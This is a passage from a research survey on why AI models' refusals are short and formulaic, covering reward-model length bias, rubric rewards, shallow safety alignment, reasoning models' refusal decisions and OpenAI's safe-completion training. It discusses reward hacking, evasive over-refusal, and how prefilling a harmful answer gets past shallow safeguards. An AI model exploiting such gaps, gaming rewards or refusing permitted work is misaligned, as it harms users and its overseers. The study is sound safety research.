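| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 81% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B, standard | 81% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 74% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B, corrected | 69% | 66% |

When the preferred reply was the shorter one, the standard Gemma reward model picked it slightly less than half the time. The model had learned a strong bias toward longer replies from data in which that bias was modest.

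The researchers then used each reward model to label pairs for direct preference optimisation. On ordinary instructions, assistants trained on labels from the standard models averaged 254 tokens (Qwen) and 267 tokens (Gemma). With labels from the corrected models, the averages were 174 and 189, about 30% lower. The training settings were otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that length bias in a reward model causes longer answers.

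The reward model's preference for length probably does not cause most of the length of long answers. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that the reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A full-page answer is well past that point. The curve might flatten at a greater length with other data, but the assistants with corrected rewards still wrote 174 tokens or more, so much of the length must come from the requests and the other training.

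Length bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, before any correction. Some of the models had already been trained to avoid length bias.

Removing the bias can also create new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell by a fixed amount for every 100 tokens. Its replies became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting the training pressure to another bias.

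A length penalty could encourage refusals. With a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, one of the settings Lamparth and colleagues used, a 15-token refusal would lose 0.6 points and a 400-token answer would lose 16. Conversely, a reward model that favors longer responses gives a long harmful answer an advantage over a short refusal, and the safety part of the reward has to outweigh that advantage.

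### Why the bias might spare refusals

The curve that Zhao, Cai and colleagues measured makes short refusals harder to explain. A one-sentence refusal has perhaps 10 to 20 tokens, the range where reward rises fastest with length. If the same curve applied to refusals, training would push them to get longer more strongly than it pushes longer responses.

One possible explanation is that developers score refusals and answers differently. Many now use a rubric, a list of criteria for each request. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward for a reply is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

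$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. This version is for criteria with positive weights, the only kind in their data. If a rubric lists ten equally important facts, each sentence that supplies a missing fact adds 0.1.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions. The model improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that require particular content. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original and rated the trained model's replies as less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Content criteria were associated with longer replies that made more claims, though the researchers describe this evidence as correlational.

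Under the grading instructions in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a reply meets a criterion that forbids something only if no part of the reply violates it. An extra sentence can't help a reply that already passes such a criterion, but it can make the reply fail.

A simple calculation shows what this could do to refusals. It is a theoretical model, not an experimental finding, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the safety score is 1 if nothing in the reply breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. Each sentence has a 2% chance of breaking the policy, independently of the others, perhaps because an explanation reveals too much or the grader misreads it. A refusal of $n$ sentences then has an expected score of

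$$0.98^n$$

That is 0.98 for one sentence and about 0.82 for ten. A reward that pays nothing for explanation would therefore favour the shorter refusal. Now add a length bonus of $b$ for each sentence, so that the expected total is $0.98^n + bn$:

| Sentences in the refusal | No length bonus | Bonus of 0.01 per sentence | Bonus of 0.03 per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
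| 10 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.12 |

The ten-sentence refusal's expected safety score is about 0.163 lower than the one-sentence refusal's. It has nine more sentences, so the two tie when the bonus per sentence is $0.163/9$, or about 0.018. When the bonus is above roughly 0.02, every added sentence raises the total, so longer refusals score higher than short ones.

The calculation depends on the risk that extra sentences carry as well as the lack of reward for explanation. If extra sentences carried no risk, refusals of every length would score 1, and training on the reward would leave refusals as long as the fine-tuning examples had made them.

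With a constant bonus per sentence, the best refusal is either one sentence or as long as the system allows. This is because the risk of failure lowers the expected reward slightly less with each further sentence, as the reply is more likely to have failed already. But a bonus that stops growing, like the curve Zhao, Cai and colleagues found, can favour a middle length. If the bonus were 0.03 for each of the first five sentences and nothing after that, the best refusal would have five sentences. The same mechanism could produce bare refusals in one model and a paragraph of explanation in another, depending on how the developers balanced the rewards.

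Some evidence supports the assumption that longer replies are riskier. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians gave a failing harmlessness score to 23% of shorter answers and 50% of longer ones. But these were medical answers rather than refusals, and the longer ones may have dealt with harder cases.

The risk may be small for refusals, because Zhang and colleagues' judge did not mark them down for padding. With that judge, only sentences with new content would be likely to add much risk, so a model could pad its refusals to get a higher score for length. But Hu and colleagues' results suggest that padding might not raise the score, because GPT-4 rated added information above repetition or irrelevant detail.

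Actual training rewards are also more complicated than the calculation. For harmless requests, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages an ordinary reward model's score with a language model's judgement of whether the reply is a refusal. A mixture like this can combine a pass-or-fail judgement with length bias. Other rewards differ from the calculation by design. OpenAI's rule-based reward penalised extra content directly, and its safe-completion reward gives credit for safe help.

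### Evasiveness in early human feedback

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's previous assistant, which was trained on human preferences, often refused to answer controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could also keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this behaviour to feedback from crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

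The way Anthropic collected the data makes this plausible. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and then chose the more harmless of two. An evasive reply does well in that comparison because it contains nothing harmful, and a good explanation adds no advantage unless the worker happens to value it. Bai and colleagues point out that always answering "I don't know" would make an assistant harmless but useless.

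"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" replaced human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgements, aiming for an assistant that explains its objections instead of evading the request. The model also revised its own harmful replies and was then trained on the revisions. In one example, it first helps with a request to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The revision says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and could lead to legal trouble, without apologising or claiming to be unable to help.

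When crowdworkers later compared the assistants, the researchers told them to prefer the less evasive reply if both were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues say this narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between an assistant trained only to be helpful and one trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness. So instructions to raters can change how highly they score evasive refusals.

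This history fits the pass-or-fail account, but a reply's length doesn't determine whether it is evasive. Even a one-sentence refusal can give a clear reason. Bai and colleagues also don't say whether crowdworkers preferred a one-sentence refusal to a longer, equally evasive one.

### Refusals among preferred and rejected replies

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier account. Oprea and Bâra found that refusals were almost equally common among preferred and rejected replies, at about 72% to 73%, and concluded that refusal alone does not introduce a strong bias. Their dataset, HH-RLHF, comes from the same earlier Anthropic project in which, according to Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness.

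Both claims could be true, because the dataset mixes helpfulness comparisons with harmlessness comparisons. If crowdworkers preferred refusals in the harmlessness task and disliked them in the helpfulness task, the two effects could cancel out. Oprea and Bâra did not separate the tasks, so their overall rates can't show whether this happened.

The rates are also doubtful. The paper does not explain how it identified refusals, and 72% is surprisingly high for data that include many ordinary requests for help. None of the six final replies in its printed samples is a plain refusal.

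The researchers may have searched whole conversations instead of only the final replies. They report average lengths of 956 characters for preferred texts and 940 for rejected ones, which would fit whole conversations. In the printed samples, both versions of a conversation are identical until the last reply, so a refusal phrase in an earlier turn would be counted in both versions and bring the two rates closer together.

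Shared turns do not affect the average difference in length, since they add the same number of characters to both versions. Preferred replies were only about 16 characters, or 3 words, longer on average. Yet Shen and colleagues, and Zhao, Cai and colleagues, observed a strong length bias in reward models trained on this dataset. A small average difference in the data therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect on training.

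Oprea and Bâra also tested whether an explicit measure of refusal helped a reward model predict people's choices. It raised accuracy from 72% to 74%, while a measure of length raised it to 75% and a measure of toxicity to 78%. Knowing whether a reply refuses therefore improves the predictions slightly, at least with their method of detecting refusals. The test does not show which kind of refusal people preferred.

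In the clinical study, refusing and referring the patient elsewhere explained almost none of the clinicians' choices. This is weak evidence that clinicians are indifferent to refusals, because the models rarely refused (about 5% of the shorter answers and under 2% of the longer ones) and the questions were clinical rather than harmful.

### How users and reward models judge the same strategies

Raters who judge harmlessness may reward evasiveness, but users who want an answer do not. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people in the United States each rated replies to eight requests, for a total of 3,840 requests. Each request seemed neutral, such as asking for classic jokes, and came with a harmless or malicious motive for the participant to imagine. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

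The table gives estimated average ratings from 1 to 7. Higher scores are better for satisfaction and transparency, but worse for frustration.

| Kind of reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

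Among the alternatives to full compliance, people preferred partial compliance, which gives only general information. Refusals with an explanation scored 1.5 points higher than direct refusals for transparency, but only about 0.8 points higher for satisfaction.

Participants liked full compliance best even when they imagined a malicious motive. Training on user satisfaction alone would therefore favour harmful answers over refusals. Among refusals, it would favour explanations or partial help over a bare apology, so user preferences probably don't explain one-sentence refusals.

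The study also scored the five strategies with five ordinary reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge, which it counts as a sixth reward model. When neutral requests came with a malicious motive, the scores from most of the six shifted considerably, from favouring full or partial compliance to favouring direct refusals and refusals with an explanation. Several then ranked direct refusal highest. Partial compliance, the users' favourite alternative, often ranked lowest.

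A preference for length alone can't explain these rankings, because direct refusal is normally the shortest strategy. Something else must have affected the scores enough to outweigh any length bias, as the pass-or-fail account requires. That account could also explain the low scores for partial compliance, since a vague attempt to help may look like a violation.

The reward models' rankings differed, however. On a second set of requests that looked harmful, two of the models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. An assistant trained with either would have an incentive to comply at length, unless another part of the reward counteracted that incentive.

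The study is weaker evidence about the length of refusals, because the strategies differ in content as well as length. A reward model might rank a direct refusal above an explained one because of the explanation's content rather than its length. A cleaner test would give reward models several refusals of the same request, with the same decision and tone, and vary only the amount of explanation. Adding versions with padding instead of explanation would separate the effect of information from the effect of word count.

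The paper suggests that reward models help explain why language models rarely use partial compliance. The nine language models it tested mostly refused directly or with an explanation. But the study did not train any of them with the reward models it examined, so their refusal style may have another cause.

### What reward can explain

Of the effects of reward, longer answers have the strongest evidence. The bias toward length comes from general comparisons of answer quality, so it can arise without safety training. The evidence for harmful answers is indirect, because Zhao, Cai and colleagues measured replies to ordinary instructions. An assistant that complies with a harmful request could show the same bias. Comparing harmful answers from assistants trained with standard reward models and with ones corrected for length bias would test this directly.

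Reward is a less certain explanation for brief refusals, because an ordinary reward model can favour longer responses. Reward would keep refusals short only if it penalised extra content, or if the risk of adding a sentence outweighed the length bonus. To establish this for a commercial assistant, researchers would need to know how heavily its developers weighted safety and helpfulness, and how long its refusals were before and after reinforcement learning.

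Stock wording is harder still to attribute to reward. *Let Them Down Easy!* can't test it, because its instructions told GPT-4o to avoid templates and not to begin several replies with phrases such as "I cannot". But the mathematics of reinforcement learning gives some indication of what to expect. Developers usually penalise an assistant for drifting too far from a reference model, often the fine-tuned model it started as. Lamparth and colleagues give the ideal result of such training as

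$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two wordings of a refusal receive the same reward, their relative probabilities stay the same. A reward that is indifferent to wording would therefore preserve a template from fine-tuning, but it would not create one.

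A small difference in reward could have a large effect on which refusal a model uses. Suppose a model uses two refusal sentences equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4, so the model would use it 88% of the time. This could happen even if the difference in score came from noise in the reward model and no rater had ever preferred that sentence.

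## Why training settles on the first few words

Reinforcement learning can preserve a refusal template a model has already learned, but this doesn't explain why the stock phrase opens the reply. Qi and colleagues attribute its position to a shortcut in training. Once a reply begins with "I cannot", ordinary language patterns make a safe continuation likely, so training can prevent harmful answers by changing little beyond the first few words. They call the result shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training has changed the model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of its replies.

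### What a refusal prefix does to a base model

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models, supplied the first words of each reply, and let the models write the rest. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
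| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained versions, given no opening, replied harmfully to 0% (Llama-2) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the instructions. The longest prefix therefore made the base models about as safe as the safety-trained ones on these requests. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to help, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. "I apologize" alone worked less well, probably because an apology can also introduce an answer.

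These results show that training could produce refusals by changing only the opening, but not that it does so. Chat models do rely on such openings. The tuned version of Gemma began 96.7% of its replies to the same instructions with "I am unable", and the tuned Llama-2 used its stock openings about as often. But refusals could also begin alike if training had changed every part of them. To see how far into a reply the changes extend, Qi and colleagues compared the tuned and base models token by token.

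### Measuring the change at each token

They used KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. At position $k$ in a reply, the divergence of the tuned model from the base model is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the reply so far and the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The value is 0 if the two models make identical predictions. It is large if the tuned model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

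As an invented example, suppose the first token can only be "I" or "To". The tuned model gives "I" a probability of 0.95, and the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is $0.95 \log(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 \log(0.05/0.90)$, or about 2.0. If the tuned model gives a later token a probability of 0.60 and the base model gives it 0.55, again with one alternative, the divergence is about 0.005.

Qi and colleagues computed the divergence at each token of harmful answers to the 330 instructions. The tuned and base models received the same request and the answer up to that point, then predicted the next token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The tuned models were very unlikely to start a harmful answer, but when given the first several words of one, their predictions were close to those of the base models.

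The pattern also appears in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that the divergence on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 at early tokens to about 0.5 later. The later value is still well above zero, so tuning also affected the rest of the reply, though less than the opening.

Part of this pattern is unrelated to safety. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned and base models on 1,000 varied instructions. The tuned Llama-2 model chose the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions, and one of the base model's top three at 92.2%. The models differed most early in the reply and less as it went on. Training on mathematics has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), reinforcement learning changed two models' predictions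 most near the start of their solutions, less in the middle and slightly more again towards the end.

Any chat assistant begins its replies differently from a web page, so a large divergence from the base model at the first tokens is, on its own, weak evidence about safety training. It is better to compare two tuned models, only one of which has safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports such a comparison for a method in which the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond. The safety-trained model and its unaligned counterpart differed most around the token stating the decision, while both differed from the base model from the first token onward. Safety training therefore seems to have its largest effect where the decision falls, which in an ordinary chat model is the opening of the reply.

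### Why imitation teaches little after the opening

Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write replies that begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. A model that learns to imitate normal refusals therefore gets no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer, even though supervised fine-tuning covers every token of each example.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) calls this gap "refusal position bias" and found signs of it in two Llama 3 chat models. The researchers collected 800 replies from each model to harmful requests designed to get past its safeguards. Refusal words appeared within the first five tokens in 478 of the 8B model's replies and later in only two. For the 70B model, the counts were 441 and two. A word search can miss unusual refusals, but it would have to miss a great many to explain this difference.

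The other part of the explanation concerns the tokens that the examples do contain. A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the next token in the example has probability $p$, the training signal that raises its score is proportional to

$$1 - p$$

When the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.01 as the first token, the training signal is 0.99, close to its maximum. If a later token already has a probability of 0.95, the signal is 0.05. Once the opening has made the rest of a refusal predictable, the model has less to learn from the later tokens.

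*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument into a proof for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The paper also checks the argument's main assumption with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions for both refusals and harmful answers.

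The proof assumes that these probabilities approach 1, but Lyu and colleagues describe the measured values as around 0.5. They consider this high for ordinary prose, where many words could come next. But a token with a probability of 0.5 still produces half the maximum signal, and a long refusal has many such tokens. The argument explains why each later token contributes less to training than the opening does, but not why the later tokens together would contribute almost nothing.

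Bach and colleagues propose instead that the weights that shape the opening receive training signals from more positions than the weights that matter only later, because every later prediction depends on the early tokens. This would apply to fine-tuning on any subject, which fits the early changes that Lin and colleagues found on varied instructions.

The preference data may add to the imbalance. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) found that the difference between preferred and rejected replies is often concentrated in their early tokens. A method that learns from those pairs can therefore improve most by getting the opening right.

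### Why reinforcement learning teaches little after the opening

During reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. If it has learned to open with a refusal whenever a request is harmful, it almost never produces the start of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues point out that the model then receives hardly any penalty for how it would have continued such an answer.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this into a theorem. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. The training signal from position $t$ is the average, over possible beginnings of the reply, of

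$$\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The second term is the direction in which the model's weights $\theta$ would have to move to make token $y_t$ more likely. The covariance is zero if every possible token at that position leaves the expected harm unchanged, so training doesn't favor one token over another there.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal two times out of three, and the expected harm is 0 after a refusal and 0.9 after any other opening. Before the reply begins, the expected harm is 0.3. The first words lower it by 0.3 or raise it by 0.6, which gives training a strong signal. After "I cannot", the expected harm is 0 whether the model continues with "help" or "assist", so training on harm alone has no effect on that choice.

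Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point in a response after which harm is settled, and shows that positions beyond it contribute nothing to reducing expected harm. On this view, shallow alignment is the best solution to the problem developers set, and more data or better optimisation would not change it.

The theorem applies less well to actual rewards, which rarely depend on harm alone. OpenAI's rule-based reward, for example, penalised extra content in refusals, so the later words of a refusal affected the score. Even a score based only on harm can depend on later words if an explanation might reveal too much. The harm horizon also probably comes later in a partial answer, because its harm depends on which details it includes.

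Young also takes into account that a model uses the same weights at every position. Changes that improve the opening can shift later predictions as a side effect, but those shifts would be unrelated to harm. This could explain the divergence of about 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured late in replies. To test this, Young would check whether the tuned model is any more likely than the base model to return to a refusal at those positions.

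### What happens to the long answer

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training reduces the first factor to 0 but leaves the second at 1. The model never gives the answer because it no longer starts it, but it can still write the rest. Attackers exploit this weakness to get harmful answers from models that normally refuse.

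Later models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) examined several model families, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4. The models refused reliably at the start of a reply but much less often once a harmful answer was under way. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often than most, but it too usually continued after a longer stretch of harmful text. This was not simply a failure to recognise the harm, because a simple classifier could detect it with over 99% accuracy from the models' activations at the tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn.

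This evidence suggests that safety training isn't what makes harmful answers long. It makes long harmful answers rarer, but not much shorter. If safety training barely changes how a model continues a harmful answer, the length must come mostly from what the user asked for, pretraining and general training in how to answer.

The evidence is indirect, though, because average divergence does not measure length. A change in the end token's probability at a few positions could add or remove whole paragraphs while hardly affecting the average. Comparing complete harmful answers from models with and without safety training would show whether the training changes their length.

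### Why the opening is formulaic but the refusal can be long

The shortcut explains formulaic openings well. If a few words decide whether a reply is safe, training should strongly favour producing those words reliably and do little to encourage variety. The shortcut doesn't determine which words the model uses, since Llama-2 and Gemma learned different phrases and several prefixes made the base models much safer. But an explicit statement of inability prevented more harmful replies than an apology alone, so training might favour openings that rule out an answer more clearly.

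Training can also make a model safe without a stock opening. The models that Kim and Kim trained on rationales alone complied with few harmful requests, although the training examples contained no refusal statement. Models evidently learn to rely on a stock opening when the examples contain one.

This account gives no reason to expect refusals to be short. Llama-2's replies nearly always began with a stock phrase, but one of its refusals ran to 325 tokens. Opening with "I cannot" makes a harmful continuation unlikely, but the model can then either stop or write three paragraphs on ethics.

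If training changed only the opening, a refusal's length would depend on how the base model tends to finish refusals. This might explain some short refusals, since LLaMA 1 often refused bluntly before any tuning. It fits Vicuna less well, because Vicuna was built on LLaMA 1 but its refusals were long. Vicuna's tuning must have either affected more than the first few words or produced an opening that led to a longer continuation.

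Lin and colleagues' results suggest how small changes could have this effect. In the three pairs of models they compared, the base model ranked only 5% to 7% of the tuned model's tokens below its top three choices, but these included "However", "Instead" and "Remember". A model that writes "Instead" after declining has to add an alternative, and one that writes "Remember" usually adds a closing reminder. Most of the words that follow could be ones the base model was already likely to write.

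Qi and colleagues measured divergence on harmful answers rather than refusals, so their measurements can't test this. A suitable test would be to give a tuned model and its base model the same first sentence of a refusal, then compare the probabilities each model assigns to the end token and to words such as "Instead".

### Where reasoning models decide

An ordinary chat model has to start its reply immediately, so its first words largely settle whether it will refuse. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or working text, before it replies. It could use this text to weigh the request and decide whether to refuse before it starts the reply.

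In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested four open models on 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. For each request, they generated five chains of thought, then five replies from each chain. If the request alone determined whether the model refused, replies from different chains would vary no more than replies from the same chain. In all four models, replies from the same chain varied considerably less, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses.

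They then looked for when the outcome became fixed in two of the models, using 32 requests for which it depended heavily on the chain of thought. They cut each chain after successive sentences and had the model finish it ten times from each point. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, the first sentence often settled the outcome, and two first sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The models also differ in size, so the training method may not explain this difference.

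The decision may take shape even before the reasoning begins. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of request. The first token itself predicted the outcome much less well, so the classifier was using information in the activations that wasn't visible in the word.

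Ri and colleagues also found that the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. The written reasoning often appeared to reverse the decision, but about 74% of these apparent reversals came when the outcome was already nearly certain. Turning reasoning on or off left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests.

The two studies' findings on GPT-OSS-20B seem to conflict, probably in large part because they used different requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point of decision only in cases where different chains led to different outcomes, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, many of which were probably easy to classify. An early prediction can also be right most of the time even if the decision isn't final.

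Some reasoning models seem to lose their tendency to refuse just before they reply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked an internal signal that predicts refusal. In several models with weak safeguards, the signal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the reply. Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking, which had better safeguards, showed little or no drop. In the models with weak safeguards, the start of the visible reply was therefore still critical, even after a long chain of thought.

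Training a model to reason about safety can spread the changes over more of its output. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that divergence from the base model is high throughout the output on safety requests and low on general requests. By Young's argument, high divergence late in the text need not make a model safer, since it may reflect only a new style of reasoning. But the result does show that training need not concentrate its changes in the first few words.

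None of these studies measured how reasoning affects the wording or length of refusals. One of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples suggests that the effect can be small. In its reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B identified the policy that applied to a request about an illegal drug laboratory and concluded that it had to refuse, but its reply to the user was just "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

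## What happens to refusals when the training is changed

A model can reason about a safety policy at length and still refuse in one stock sentence, as GPT-OSS-20B did. If training causes these stock refusals, changing the training should change them. In August 2025, OpenAI compared safe-completion training with its earlier refusal training and reported that the refusals did change.

### How safe-completion works

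OpenAI had trained o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it replies. Safe-completion builds on that method. To make the fine-tuning examples, Yuan and colleagues gave a reasoning model a safety-related request and the relevant policy, and told it to consult the policy. They kept its reasoning and its reply, discarded examples with unsafe replies, and removed the policy from the request. The model trained on these examples has to reproduce reasoning about a policy it can't see, so it learns the policy's content.

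Under deliberative alignment, the instructions for these examples told the model to either comply or refuse. Safe-completion gives it three options:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers a harmless request in full.
- **Safe-completion:** if the policy restricts the content without forbidding it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail.
- **Refusal with redirection:** if the model can't safely meet any part of the request, it declines politely, gives a brief reason and suggests something else.

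Every option goes beyond a bare apology. In one of the paper's training examples, a user asks whether they can pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The 66-word reply declines, warns that shoplifting is illegal and can have serious consequences, and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply by

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply that fully respects the policy has $s = 1$, a severe violation has $s = 0$, and borderline violations fall in between. A reply can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. Because the reward multiplies the two scores, a reply needs both.

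The table applies this formula to invented replies to a harmful request. The safety values for the refusals come from the earlier pass-or-fail calculation, in which each sentence had a 2% chance of breaking the policy.

| Invented reply | Helpfulness | Expected safety | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal, one sentence | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Refusal padded to ten sentences | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
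| Ten-sentence refusal with alternatives | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Three-sentence refusal with one alternative | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Full harmful answer | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

With a pass-or-fail reward, the bare refusal would score highest. Under this formula, the ten-sentence refusal with alternatives earns more than twice as much as the bare one. Its expected safety would have to drop below about 0.33 for the bare refusal to score higher, since $0.20 \times 0.98 / 0.60 \approx 0.33$. But padding lowers the reward, and the three-sentence refusal scores highest. The formula therefore discourages empty refusals without necessarily encouraging long ones.

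Offering an alternative also weakens one cause of formulaic wording, because the alternative has to suit the user's request. The refusal could still open with the same words every time.

### The controlled experiment

Yuan and colleagues built two models to differ only in safety method, both with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. They gave the models about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users and collected four replies to each request.

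A reasoning model graded every reply as safe or unsafe, then rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. A hard refusal scored 1, a reply that only educated the user about safety scored 2, partial help or a useful alternative scored 3, and a full answer scored 4.

On malicious requests, the two models were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model's safe replies scored on average more than 1 point higher for helpfulness. The gains on harmless and ambiguous requests were small. A bare refusal always scores 1, so a gain of more than 1 point on malicious requests means that many bare refusals were replaced by replies with some useful content. This is good evidence that the safety training method affects whether a refusal is bare.

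The experiment is much less informative about length, because Yuan and colleagues do not report how long the replies were. They also did not measure how often the refusals repeated the same wording. Helpfulness is a poor substitute for length, since one sentence that names a suitable helpline could score higher than a page of apology.

Safe-completion changed both the example replies and the reward, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Mu and colleagues' results suggest that the reward matters a good deal.

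Human reviewers also preferred the safe-completion model. Three to five people compared the two models' replies to each of 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%, and the two equally helpful in the rest.

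These reviewers weren't using a scale that automatically gives a bare refusal the lowest score, so such a scale can't explain their preference. But their preference is only indirect evidence about refusals, because people often favour longer replies, as the clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study did, and because the requests included harmless ones that both models could answer.

### Effects on harmful answers

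Safe-completion training may also make a model's remaining unsafe replies less harmful. The safe-completion model's unsafe replies tended to be less severe in both the controlled pair and the comparison of o3 with GPT-5. On 620 biology requests, graders rated 43% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 15% of GPT-5's.

A reward that penalises more harmful replies more heavily favours replies that leave out dangerous details, even after the model has begun to help. This qualifies the earlier finding that safety training changes little after the first few words of a reply. The harmful answers might be shorter, or they might be just as long but vaguer.

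In the controlled experiment, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained model on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

### Two reasoning models, two kinds of refusal

o3's reasoning about the malicious-sounding explosives request identified the relevant policy and concluded several times over that it had to refuse. Its reply to the user was an eight-word apology. GPT-5 received the version that read like an engineering exercise. Its reasoning also concluded that it should refuse, but went on to plan what it could safely offer, such as industry standards and general safety advice. The refusal it then wrote ran to about 165 words, although the user had asked for a concise reply.

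The two refusals answer different wordings, so the contrast between them is less direct than it looks. o3 complied in full with the engineering version. GPT-5 might also have been briefer with the malicious version, because under OpenAI's revised policy the model should disengage with a courteous refusal when a user clearly intends harm.

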